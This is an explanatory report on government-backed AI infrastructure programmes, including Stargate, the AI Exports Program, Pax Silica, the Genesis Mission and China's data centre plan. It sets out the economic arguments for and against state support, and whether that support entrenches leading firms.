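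1. JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion for the site.
2. Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which are investment and data centre firms, develop the buildings.
3. Oracle leases the buildings and installs the chips.
4. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing.

The joint venture from the White House announcement is not part of this sequence, so its best-known site could open even though the venture itself had raised little money.

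In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more American sites, bringing its planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and over $400 billion of investment over the following three years. These plans may overlap with OpenAI's chip orders, such as its agreements for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom, because those chips could be installed at the same sites. Adding up all of OpenAI's announcements would probably count some capacity twice.

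Plans outside the United States are less advanced. Stargate UAE was scheduled to open in 2026. OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a site in Argentine Patagonia that would cost up to $25 billion. By May 2026, Argentina's economy ministry had not received a formal application for the investment incentives that a project of this size would be expected to seek.

OpenAI's totals are plans, not money already spent. As a rough check, its compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, which is a tenth of the $500 billion announced for Stargate and has to cover all of OpenAI's suppliers. The companies that own the buildings and chips pay for them before collecting rent from OpenAI, so their spending may run ahead of OpenAI's. But at the end of 2026, Stargate is still a partly working campus and a set of sites under development, and most of the $500 billion has been announced but not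 spent.

### The American AI Exports Program

While Stargate mainly adds capacity in the United States, the American AI Exports Program is meant to sell American AI abroad before Chinese companies such as Huawei sell theirs. Trump ordered the program in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. The department announced it on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

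The basic unit is a consortium of companies with a complete package to sell. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms. A package must cover five layers:

- hardware, including chips, servers and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- cybersecurity
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

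The company that supplies the largest part of a layer by value must belong to the consortium. An American company with no foreign parent must lead the consortium as its "anchor member", and it must affirm that it has sold abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. A large established firm will qualify for this role more easily than a startup, though a startup can still join as an ordinary member.

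Applicants can expect Commerce to treat the hardware as American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Suppose a package contains $60 million of chips with 30 percent American content and $40 million of servers and other equipment with 80 percent. The American content is then

0.30 × $60 million + 0.80 × $40 million = $50 million

That is 50 percent of the hardware, so the package narrowly misses the 51 percent threshold. The threshold is hard to meet because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Commerce may ask for changes, but it can also approve a package that falls short.

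The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to a model. An open-weight model can also qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, unless the model's developer comes from a "country of concern" such as China. An American consortium therefore cannot build its package on the Chinese open-weight models that have become popular on OpenRouter.

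The Department of Commerce decides which packages to approve after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. It sets no quota, does not rank applicants, and intends to designate every package it finds to be in the national interest. Designation brings introductions to foreign officials, priority handling of export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders, but it does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. The department's *AI Consortia* promises "priority access to federal financing" in its headings, but further down the same page it offers only priority routing for referrals.

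Priority in licensing became more valuable in November 2026, when Commerce tightened its chip controls. Exporters now need licences for more countries, so they benefit more from quick decisions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. The rule also covers the UAE, except where every party has prior approval. It is narrower than the Biden-era rule it replaces, but stricter in practice because Trump's officials had declined to enforce the earlier one.

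Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their concern has some basis in the terms, which require an applicant to identify foreign competition and explain the American interest in its target market, but not to name a buyer or show that a sale would fail without help. If Microsoft would have sold a cloud service to a foreign ministry without the programme, supporting that sale achieves very little.

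### The "national champions" list

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was about to name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI. The report, relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, listed Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the expected companies. The champions would get faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal finance, the same benefits that the exports programme offers.

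Commerce published a list of consortia on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 33 consortia led by 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Of the five companies in the Journal's report, the Free Press Journal article places only Microsoft on the list, but it covers companies with Indian American chief executives and does not name every anchor. Nvidia may well take part without leading a consortium, because it has to be a member of any consortium in which its chips are the most valuable part of the hardware.

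It is less clear whether this was the list the Journal meant. The matching benefits and dates suggest that it was, and counting companies that joined without leading a consortium could bring the number above two dozen. But IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on the announcement, describes the champions list as a separate plan still to come. The programme's rules add to the confusion by defining a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign company that supplies most of the hardware or the models in a package for its home country. Mistral, for example, could in principle qualify in a package for France but not in one for Kenya.

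In economics, a national champion is usually one company that a government favours over its domestic rivals, so a list of 33 groups is a weak version of this. Commerce had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), so about 42 percent succeeded in the first round. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals. Commerce also planned to open a second route on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

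### Export credit and the change of name

The largest pool of public money linked to the programme belongs to the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. In May, it launched ExportAI to support the exports that Commerce designates (EXIM, 2026). ExportAI offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones (Alper and Nellis, *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing*). Commerce must license any sensitive chips before the bank can sign a deal.

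Suppose a telephone company in a poorer country wants to buy a $500 million American AI package, but commercial banks consider the loan too risky. EXIM lends the company most of the price, and the money goes to the American suppliers when they deliver. The company then repays EXIM over several years. If it stops paying, the suppliers keep the money they have received and the US government holds the bad loan.

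The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts EXIM's legal ceiling on outstanding loans at $135 billion, of which it had used about $34.1 billion. The remaining $100 billion or so is unused lending authority that has to cover exports of every kind, though it is sometimes treated as money for AI. EXIM's future was also uncertain at the start of December. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, reports that Congress had to decide whether to extend the bank's mandate or close it. When an earlier mandate lapsed in 2015, the bank could not approve new loans for about five months. One renewal proposal would raise the ceiling to $205 billion.

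ExportAI is now called ExportSI. EXIM attributes the change to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. Commerce now refers to the American SI Exports Program, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) presents a new office as the main gateway for "SI" exports. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human. Official American documents since September also use the term for ordinary AI products, so a reference to "SI exports" is not evidence that anyone has built such a system.

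### Pax Silica

While the exports programme covers what American companies sell, Pax Silica covers what they and their foreign partners need to buy, from minerals upwards. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a coalition of countries that want AI supply chains they can trust. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral that yields silicon.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today carries the text along with the announcement. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, and they agree that sensitive items and critical infrastructure need protection. They define sensitive items as any goods, software, materials or knowledge essential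 to the supply chain whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They define critical infrastructure to include ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

These definitions are broad enough to cover most of the chain, but the signatories promise little about what they will do. They resolve to set up working groups, and the announcement proposes five of them:

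- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience

The text contains no budget or timetable. The signatories refer to enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government in charge of its own rules. Phrases such as "economic coercion" and "non-market policies" almost certainly refer to China, which the text does not name. A footnote explains the new American term: "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'"

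The signatories cover some chokepoints better than others. South Korea, the leader in high-bandwidth memory, signed, but Taiwan (home of TSMC) and the Netherlands (home of ASML) did not. A coalition can help its members find new sources of gallium, but they still depend on outside companies for advanced packaging and leading-edge lithography.

Commerce's new chip rule took effect four days after the signing and restricts three of the signatories. Singapore and the UAE now fall under the licence requirements. Israel's chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expect those without an existing approval to face immediate disruption. Washington can defend the rule by pointing to the risk that Chinese companies use advanced chips through foreign data centres. The rule still shows that the United States holds the stronger position in the partnership, because it can cut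 a partner's access to chips by regulation and the declaration gives the partner no vote.

Pax Silica's proposed $250 million fund is also small relative to the plan's aims. It would cover about ten hours of Amazon's forecast spending for 2026, which comes to about $600 million a day. The fund might pay for studies or a share of a small refinery, but it could not build an advanced fab. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department also launched a programme in August 2026 to speed trade in AI-related goods with allies. Faster trade may help companies more than the fund does.

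The coalition has also faced protests in the Philippines, which mines nickel and assembles and tests chips but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Mines, refineries and factories need land, water and local consent, which signatory governments cannot supply on behalf of the people who live near the sites.

### The Genesis Mission

Companies contribute resources to the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to build a national AI platform for scientific research. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium in October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic, Google and six others pledged the remaining $700 million.

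The pledges consist of AI tools and compute credits. A credit lets a researcher use a company's machines or models for free, up to a set value. Suppose a cloud company charges $3 for an hour on a GPU and spends $1 running it. A credit with a face value of $3 million costs the company $1 million if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, and the full $3 million if it could have rented them to paying customers. The $2.4 billion is therefore an upper estimate of what the companies give up, and adding it to cash grants would be a mistake.

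Federal cash makes up the smaller part of the funding. A funding round for research teams totalled $293 million, about an eighth of the companies' pledges, and had produced 278 initial awards by summer 2026. If those awards used the whole sum, they averaged about $1 million each. Large teams had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reports that companies took part in more of the awarded teams than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did.

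Researchers gain access to compute that few of them could afford. The suppliers keep their hardware and models and gain users who learn to work with their products. A laboratory that writes its code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could stay on Nvidia's chips after the credits run out, for instance. This would matter less if the Energy Department made the national platform work with several suppliers' chips. AMD's half-billion-dollar pledge at least gives researchers an alternative to Nvidia.

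### China's national data centre network

The American plans leave most choices about what to build to companies. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a Chinese plan in which the state would make many more of these choices. The plan calls for spending about $295 billion on a national network of data centres that run mostly on Chinese chips. European governments and Britain also fund public computers, but on a much smaller scale.

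It is uncertain whether China has adopted the plan. According to Udinmwen's headline, China wants to spend $295 billion, but according to the summary, Beijing is already building the network. Part of a national network does exist under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which China approved in 2022 and which concentrates data centres in eight regional hubs. Officials put direct investment in the hubs at 43.5 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, by mid-2024. The $295 billion should be read as a reported plan, not as an approved budget or a contract.

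If China carries out the plan, the requirement to use domestic chips may matter more than its total size. The requirement would work like a commitment to buy from Huawei and other Chinese designers, even if Nvidia's chips were better. That would shift part of the world market away from Nvidia and perhaps entrench Huawei inside China.

The buyers would bear the cost of weaker chips, including higher electricity bills if Chinese-owned compute does less calculation per watt. Central planners may also build in the wrong places, as reports of idle capacity in 2025 suggest, because they can add buildings faster than they find users for them.

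### The plans compared

| Plan | Who pays | Who owns | Who may use it | Who decides | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2024 plan | Private and state investors | Never settled | OpenAI as a main buyer | Altman, investors and chipmakers | Chips, power, data centres |
| Stargate | Owners, lenders and outside investors | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX; other firms own the Abilene site | OpenAI | SoftBank on finance, OpenAI on operations | Data centres and power |
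| AI Exports Program | Foreign buyers, some with US export credit | Suppliers or buyers, depending on the deal | Foreign customers that Washington accepts | Commerce designates, buyers choose | Chips to applications |
| Pax Silica | Participating governments and companies | Existing owners | No common access rule | Each government | Minerals to data centres |
| Genesis Mission | Companies in kind, federal agencies in cash | Companies keep their hardware and models | Research teams and partners | Department of Energy with other agencies | Compute and models |
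| China's network | Mainly the state, as reported | Unclear | Unclear | Central government | Chips and data centres |

| Plan | Announced or reported | Committed | Built or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2024 plan | $5–7 trillion (disputed) | Nothing known | Nothing |
| Stargate | Up to $500 billion | $52 billion in reported owners' pledges; $2.3 billion loan for Abilene | Abilene partly running from 2025; no spending total |
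| AI Exports Program | "Billions" in export credit | No sum follows from designation | 33 consortia designated |
| Pax Silica | $250 million fund | No money in the San Francisco Declaration | Declaration signed, five working groups proposed |
| Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion in tools and credits | $293 million federal funding round | 278 initial awards; no spending total |
| China's network | About $295 billion | No adopted budget reported | About $6 billion in the earlier hubs by mid-2024 |

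## The case for building at scale with state support

Companies would pay for most of what these plans promise, so supporters have to explain why a government should take part. They argue, roughly, that national security and economic growth will depend on having the most capable AI, which needs ever more compute. They say private investors will not supply some of the necessary inputs in time, such as power lines, chip plants and protection from foreign spies, and that governments can supply these or help others do so.

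OpenAI makes this argument in a series of policy papers, and the Trump administration makes a version of it in *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes AI as a race for global dominance. The fullest version for a general audience comes from Buchanan and Collins (2025) in *The AI Grand Bargain*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Both worked in the Biden White House, and they think Trump has handled much of this badly. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, and Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the essay discloses.

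### Does security depend on the largest models?

Chinese developers are a good test of the premise that capability depends on scale. Their open-weight models are popular on OpenRouter even though Chinese companies own a small share of the world's compute, so a useful model evidently does not require the most chips. But in late 2025 Buchanan and Collins judged that no Chinese firm could match the best American ones in capability. Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips, but they also help companies that have plenty. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms' much larger share of global compute also lets them absorb the cost of serving customers on a scale that Chinese firms cannot easily match.

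The argument that greater AI capability brings greater security is weaker. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank but suffered heavily when Germany learned to use it first. They offer this as a reason for the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but it also implies that a country can have the best technology and still lose. On the civilian side, AGORA's full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) similarly identifies slow adoption by large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models, as the main bottleneck. Supporters can reply that an army cannot adopt a system its country doesn't have, and that a small lead may matter a great deal in cyber-operations.

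OpenAI has not adequately supported its growth claim. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cites an internal analysis in which the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure adds more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so $1 trillion spread over three years is only about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, and part of it pays for imported chips. The estimate must therefore depend on large knock-on effects, which Lehane does not explain. He also expects OpenAI's building plans to require about 20 percent of the country's existing workers in certain skilled trades. Unless training keeps pace, many of those electricians and mechanics will come from other projects, which will then cost more or start later.

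### Which inputs still need the state?

Four companies expect to spend over $700 billion this year, so money is not generally scarce. Buchanan and Collins accept this and call it "wonderful for taxpayers", but they are concerned about electricity. They cite Anthropic's estimate that AI alone will need 50 gigawatts of new American power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020, and China now produces more than twice as much electricity.

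China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference OpenAI calls the "electron gap". (Lehane writes "51 GW, or 12%" after describing China's share of global growth, but the 12 percent is a share of China's additions, not the world's. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* correctly puts the US increase at roughly one-eighth of China's.) Lehane wants a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. Each year's additions would be twice what Anthropic estimates AI will need by 2028, though they would also cover ordinary demand and replace old plants.

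The companies could pay for many of these inputs themselves, but paying doesn't always get them built:

| Input | What holds it back | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and the chips in them | Mostly power and chip supply | Little beyond permits |
| Power plants | Reviews and grid connection | Faster decisions, federal land |
| Long transmission lines | Consent from several states, disputes over who pays | Authority over routes, rules for sharing costs |
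| Transformers and turbines | Waits that often exceed two years | Loans or orders that justify new factories |
| Advanced chip plants | Uncertain customers, higher costs than in Asia | Guarantees, grants or tax credits |
| Secured sites | Foreign intelligence services | Threat intelligence, help with vetting staff |

Power transmission may be the clearest case for state support. Lehane cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete. Even a company with $100 billion can't buy the right to run a power line across somebody else's land, and it may not want to pay for a line that hundreds of other customers will use.

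Permitting holds up power plants more than a lack of money does. Buchanan and Collins want companies, not citizens, to pay for the energy build-out, with government speeding up approvals. They ask for much less than OpenAI, which also wants loans, grants and wider tax credits. Some review delays protect rivers, air quality or neighbours, and Buchanan and Collins concede that there are good reasons for some of them. Speeding up a review can therefore harm the public even when it requires no government spending.

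### The coordination problem

OpenAI has a better argument for public money when it comes to chip plants. A chipmaker hesitates to build in the United States without customers, and customers hesitate to design chips for a plant that may never open. Suppose a chipmaker and an AI company must each decide whether to invest, with these invented payoffs in billions of dollars:

| | AI company commits | AI company waits |
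|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker builds | Chipmaker +4, AI company +4 | Chipmaker −6, AI company 0 |
| Chipmaker waits | Chipmaker 0, AI company −6 | Chipmaker 0, AI company 0 |

Together they would gain $8 billion. But if the chipmaker thinks the AI company will commit with probability p, its expected profit from building is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

The chipmaker's expected profit is positive only if the probability p is above 0.6. At even odds it expects to lose $1 billion, so it waits. The AI company reasons the same way, and the plant doesn't get built, although neither company has made a mistake.

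Now suppose the government promises to cover $5 billion of the chipmaker's loss if the customer fails to appear. The chipmaker can then lose at most $1 billion, and building is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2. At even odds it expects to gain $1.5 billion, so it builds. Once the AI company sees the plant going up, it commits, because it gains $4 billion if it does and nothing if it doesn't. In this case the government never pays out. Economists call the original situation a coordination failure, and policymakers find such problems attractive because a promise alone can fix them.

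The same reasoning applies to a data centre and a power plant that each need the other. But companies can often solve the problem themselves. The AI company could sign a contract to pay the chipmaker $6 billion if it doesn't buy, much as Nvidia has promised to take CoreWeave's unsold capacity. The state is needed only when a buyer can't make a believable promise, or when too many parties would have to sign.

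OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) proposes that the government guarantee loans for AI companies to buy American-made chips, so that manufacturers know they will have buyers. Microsoft or Google could probably commit to buying the chips without a guarantee. A younger company with less cash might not be able to, and the public would then bear the risk that it fails.

A guarantee also can't rescue a project that loses money even when everybody cooperates. If chips cost so much more to make in the United States that both companies would lose $1 billion by going ahead, they are commercially right to wait. Supporters then need to explain why the country should want the plant anyway.

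### Benefits that investors are not paid for

The usual reason for state support is insurance against losing the supply of chips. Most of the world's advanced chips come from East Asia, and OpenAI warns that a conflict, a blockade or economic coercion could stop the supply. If that happened, a plant elsewhere would help the whole economy, but its owner would receive only a fraction of the benefit.

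As an illustration, suppose an American plant costs $1 billion a year more to run than a similar one in Taiwan. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of a blockade, during which the plant would spare the American economy $100 billion in losses. The expected benefit is

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year

That is worth paying $1 billion for. But if the owner could charge only $10 billion extra for its chips during the blockade, its expected gain would be $0.2 billion a year, and no sensible investor would build the plant. Economists call the benefit the owner can't collect a positive externality. If the chance of a blockade is only 0.5 percent, the total benefit falls to $0.5 billion a year, and the plant isn't worth building for the country either. Nobody knows the true probability, so people who agree on the economics can still disagree about the subsidy.

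Materials raise the same issue. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said China "cornered the market" for rare earths. Lehane proposes a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, processed rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modelled on the national petroleum reserve. Stockpiling suits metals, which last in storage, much better than advanced chips, which soon become outdated.

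None of this requires a country to make everything itself. American laboratories depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and on Japan for specialty chemicals, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* calls complete independence a "crazy objective", since even the United States lacks it, and advises countries to hold a few chokepoints they can bargain with. The insurance argument supports a second source for the most vulnerable steps, but an ally could host it just as well as the United States.

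### What the companies would owe

Buchanan and Collins call their proposal a bargain because they expect something from the companies in return. The government would speed up energy projects, admit foreign researchers, share intelligence about hacking attempts and help companies vet staff. This protection matters because a spy who copies a model's parameters gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it, and Buchanan and Collins think the government can defend against foreign intelligence services in ways no company can.

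In return, AI companies would:

- pay for the new energy supply
- help the military and intelligence agencies adopt frontier models, with hands-on technical guidance
- meet strict security standards, like other defence contractors, if they do national security work
- explain their technology to officials and cooperate more deeply on safety testing

The paper compares this with Ford's production of B-24 bombers during the Second World War, which benefited both the company and the government. It also suggests AI could develop as American railroads did, with private companies doing most of the planning and construction while the government organised permits and set safety rules.

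The companies' obligations in this bargain are rather light. They usually help the Pentagon use AI by selling it AI, and the safety testing that the paper praises is voluntary. The paper lists "acute concentration of economic power" among the dangers of AI but proposes no conditions on prices, ownership or rivals' access to compute. The Action Plan makes at least one firmer proposal, to negotiate agreements giving the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency.

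Buchanan and Collins expect the two sides to renegotiate constantly as AI changes. A government would keep some leverage through contracts and export licences. But conditions that matter to the public are easier to obtain before it approves a data centre and its power lines, because it can hardly take these back afterwards.

### Helping firms or helping supply

Rivalry with China doesn't by itself justify government help for particular companies, though it makes all of this seem more urgent. Buchanan and Collins describe China as strong in electricity and badly short of advanced chips. That is an argument for the United States to build power capacity, which any American developer can use, and to keep the chip export controls that they accuse Trump of dismantling.

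Their warning about training moving abroad is also about electricity supply. If American firms can't get enough power at home, they may train their most advanced models in places such as the Gulf, where a host government could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch". More domestic electricity reduces that danger no matter who buys it.

In a letter to the Energy Department, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada warned that hundreds of billions of dollars were available for AI projects and would go to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the US government did not act fast (Park, 2025). The letter gives no evidence for this. Investors and cash-rich companies have since put enormous sums into American data centres, and their eagerness to fund such projects is a poor argument for government loans.

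OpenAI has proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industrial production, both to fund new supply and to give AI companies priority for equipment. Paying for a new transformer factory would make more transformers available. Moving AI companies to the front of the queue would help those companies without increasing supply for now, and a utility that needed a transformer to replace failing equipment would have to wait longer.

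Supporters reasonably reply that some help has to go to specific firms. The government can't protect a model from theft without working with the company that owns it, and only a handful of companies can build frontier models for the military. This justifies security help for those companies, but not cheap loans, and the government could offer the security help to any developer that meets a published standard.

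*AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), challenges the urgency. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, partly because American nuclear weapons still deter an attack, though the United States should still try to lead. If the paper is right about the threat, the government has time for open competitions and ordinary reviews. Buchanan and Collins would answer that China could do harm without attacking anyone, for example by writing its censorship rules into global technical standards.

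### The answer on concentration

Supporters think depending on a rival state would be worse than depending on a few large American companies. Park writes that AI is "too powerful a technology to be led and shaped by autocrats". The comparison has some force because American courts and regulators can compel an American company to change its behaviour, and voters can change the law, but they have no such power over a supplier that answers to Beijing. However, the comparison doesn't establish whether three American developers would be better than ten.

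Supporters expect growth to reduce concentration. Buchanan and Collins predict that more startups will arrive and that some companies that look unstoppable today will fall behind. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) promises that small developers and companies of all sizes will thrive if the build-out is "done right". Park wants loans and purchase guarantees that support "newer entrants", which could help a challenger that lacks the hyperscalers' cash. That term would need a definition based on size, because OpenAI is a newer entrant by age but probably used more compute than any other developer by the end of 2025.

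Supporters' best economic argument is that building more computing capacity should keep prices lower than building less would. But hourly GPU prices rose in early 2026 even as the world's compute grew, because demand from the leading developers grew faster. Smaller buyers benefit directly only if some of the new capacity reaches the open market. If one developer reserves a whole campus for ten years before it opens, a startup gains only indirectly, because that developer stops bidding for chips elsewhere.

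According to the Action Plan's text in AGORA, buyers of large-scale compute must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many startups can't afford. The plan proposes spot and forward markets, like those for oil or grain, where a buyer could purchase a week of computing now or fix the price now for a month of it next year. Such markets could widen access without subsidising any company, but they need sellers with spare capacity.

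Electricity prices depend on similar details. A grid must be large enough for its busiest hours, so a data centre that switches off during those hours needs less new equipment than one that runs all the time. OpenAI has offered to do this by pausing training runs at short notice. In April 2026 it also proposed that data centres pay their own energy costs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. But the same proposals include investment credits and subsidies for energy infrastructure, so a data centre could pay its whole electricity bill and still rely on power lines that taxpayers helped to finance. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises these measures as asking governments to pay for the company's expansion.

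## The case that state support entrenches the leading firms

Critics of these plans agree with supporters that government help matters, but think it mostly helps the companies that already lead. They come from two groups that agree on little else. One is competition and public-interest organisations, such as the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, the progressive Roosevelt Institute and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. The other is free-market critics, such as the libertarian Cato Institute, and some officials who oppose state ownership.

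The first group argues from the size of the companies. *Artificial Power*, AI Now's survey of the industry (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that public investment in very large data centres locks in "continued dominance by large AI firms". *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society (Chen, 2026), adds that because private capital is already plentiful, government help mainly makes its returns more certain.

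The Cato Institute's free-market critique, *The US Government's Equity Portfolio Hits 40 Companies*, counts 40 ownership deals that the Trump administration has announced or completed, and objects to the advantages they give the chosen companies.

### Aid that suits large firms

Some kinds of aid favour large firms even when the rules are the same for everybody. Preparing a bid for a government contract costs about as much for a small company as for a big one. If a bid costs $3 million and one in four succeeds, winning a contract costs $12 million on average, which a hyperscaler can absorb. A startup with $5 million in the bank can afford only one attempt, which will probably fail. The AI exports programme goes further, since only a company that has already sold abroad can lead a consortium.

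Tax rules can have a similar effect. Companies can again deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment from their taxable income at once, which Chen describes as hidden public spending on AI. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips pays $210 million less tax that year. It gives up deductions in later years, so its gain is having the money early. A developer that makes a loss has no tax to reduce, so it must wait to benefit. A developer that rents its chips doesn't get the deduction, although the owner may pass on part of the saving.

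Lenders, including public ones, also like projects with a dependable customer. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion federally backed loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. The loan is for the plant, but few startups could offer to buy electricity on that scale.

### Access to the people who grant licences

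Export licences depend more on personal access. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House. In July he made his case in the Oval Office, and within days Nvidia announced that the government was reversing its decision, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

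The timing suggests that Huang's lobbying worked. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that insiders credited him, while officials linked the change to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Both may have mattered. A small chip designer could have made the same argument about losing the Chinese market to local rivals, but its chief executive would probably not have got the meeting.

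### Free credits and switching costs

The free computing that companies pledged to the Genesis Mission could tie researchers to particular suppliers. Marciniak accepts that cloud credits give universities tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but warns that dependence on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit those providers' platforms and make results harder to reproduce.

Suppose a laboratory receives credits and adapts its software to one company's chips. When the credits run out, moving to another supplier would take $60,000 of staff time. A rival with equally good chips must then be at least $60,000 cheaper over the period the laboratory plans for. Switching is harder still when a chip is available in only one cloud. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) makes this complaint about Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips, because a customer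 who writes software for either also becomes dependent on the company's cloud.

Marciniak presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it. A good test would be to compare how many laboratories change supplier after their credits expire with how many do so among laboratories that paid for their own computing from the start.

### Too strategic to fail

Brennan and colleagues argue that the race with China makes leading AI companies "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* argues much the same and blames government procurement and a revolving door between industry and government.

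An expected rescue can help a company without the government ever paying for one. Suppose lenders see a 5 percent chance each year that an AI company will default, in which case they would lose 60 percent of their money. They will want about 3 percent in extra interest to cover the risk:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

If lenders think there is an even chance that the government would repay them if the company defaulted, they can charge 1.5 percent for the risk of default instead of 3 percent. On $10 billion of debt, that saves the company $150 million a year. A competitor with the same debt and risk that nobody expects the government to rescue still pays the full $300 million.

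The stock market adds to the pressure for a rescue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the government let one of them collapse, many people would blame it for the losses in their retirement accounts.

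Later events have weakened one part of AI Now's argument. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon, which made a bailout look likely. Anthropic's rapid growth has since shown that the leading developers do have paying customers, although revenue isn't profit and the companies have taken on far more debt.

### Regulators and their partners

A government that relies on a company for its national plans may hesitate to act against it. Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia to create more competition, "before I learned the facts here". His aides told him it would be very hard, and Mukherjee reports that he dropped the idea. According to Mezha's Ukrainian report *Трамп передумав розділяти NVIDIA та дозволив продаж чипів у Китай*, the Justice Department had considered an antitrust case against Nvidia under Biden,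 but a case was unlikely after Trump's remarks. Brennan and colleagues write that Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission, promised to pursue technology monopolies while taking a hands-off approach to AI.

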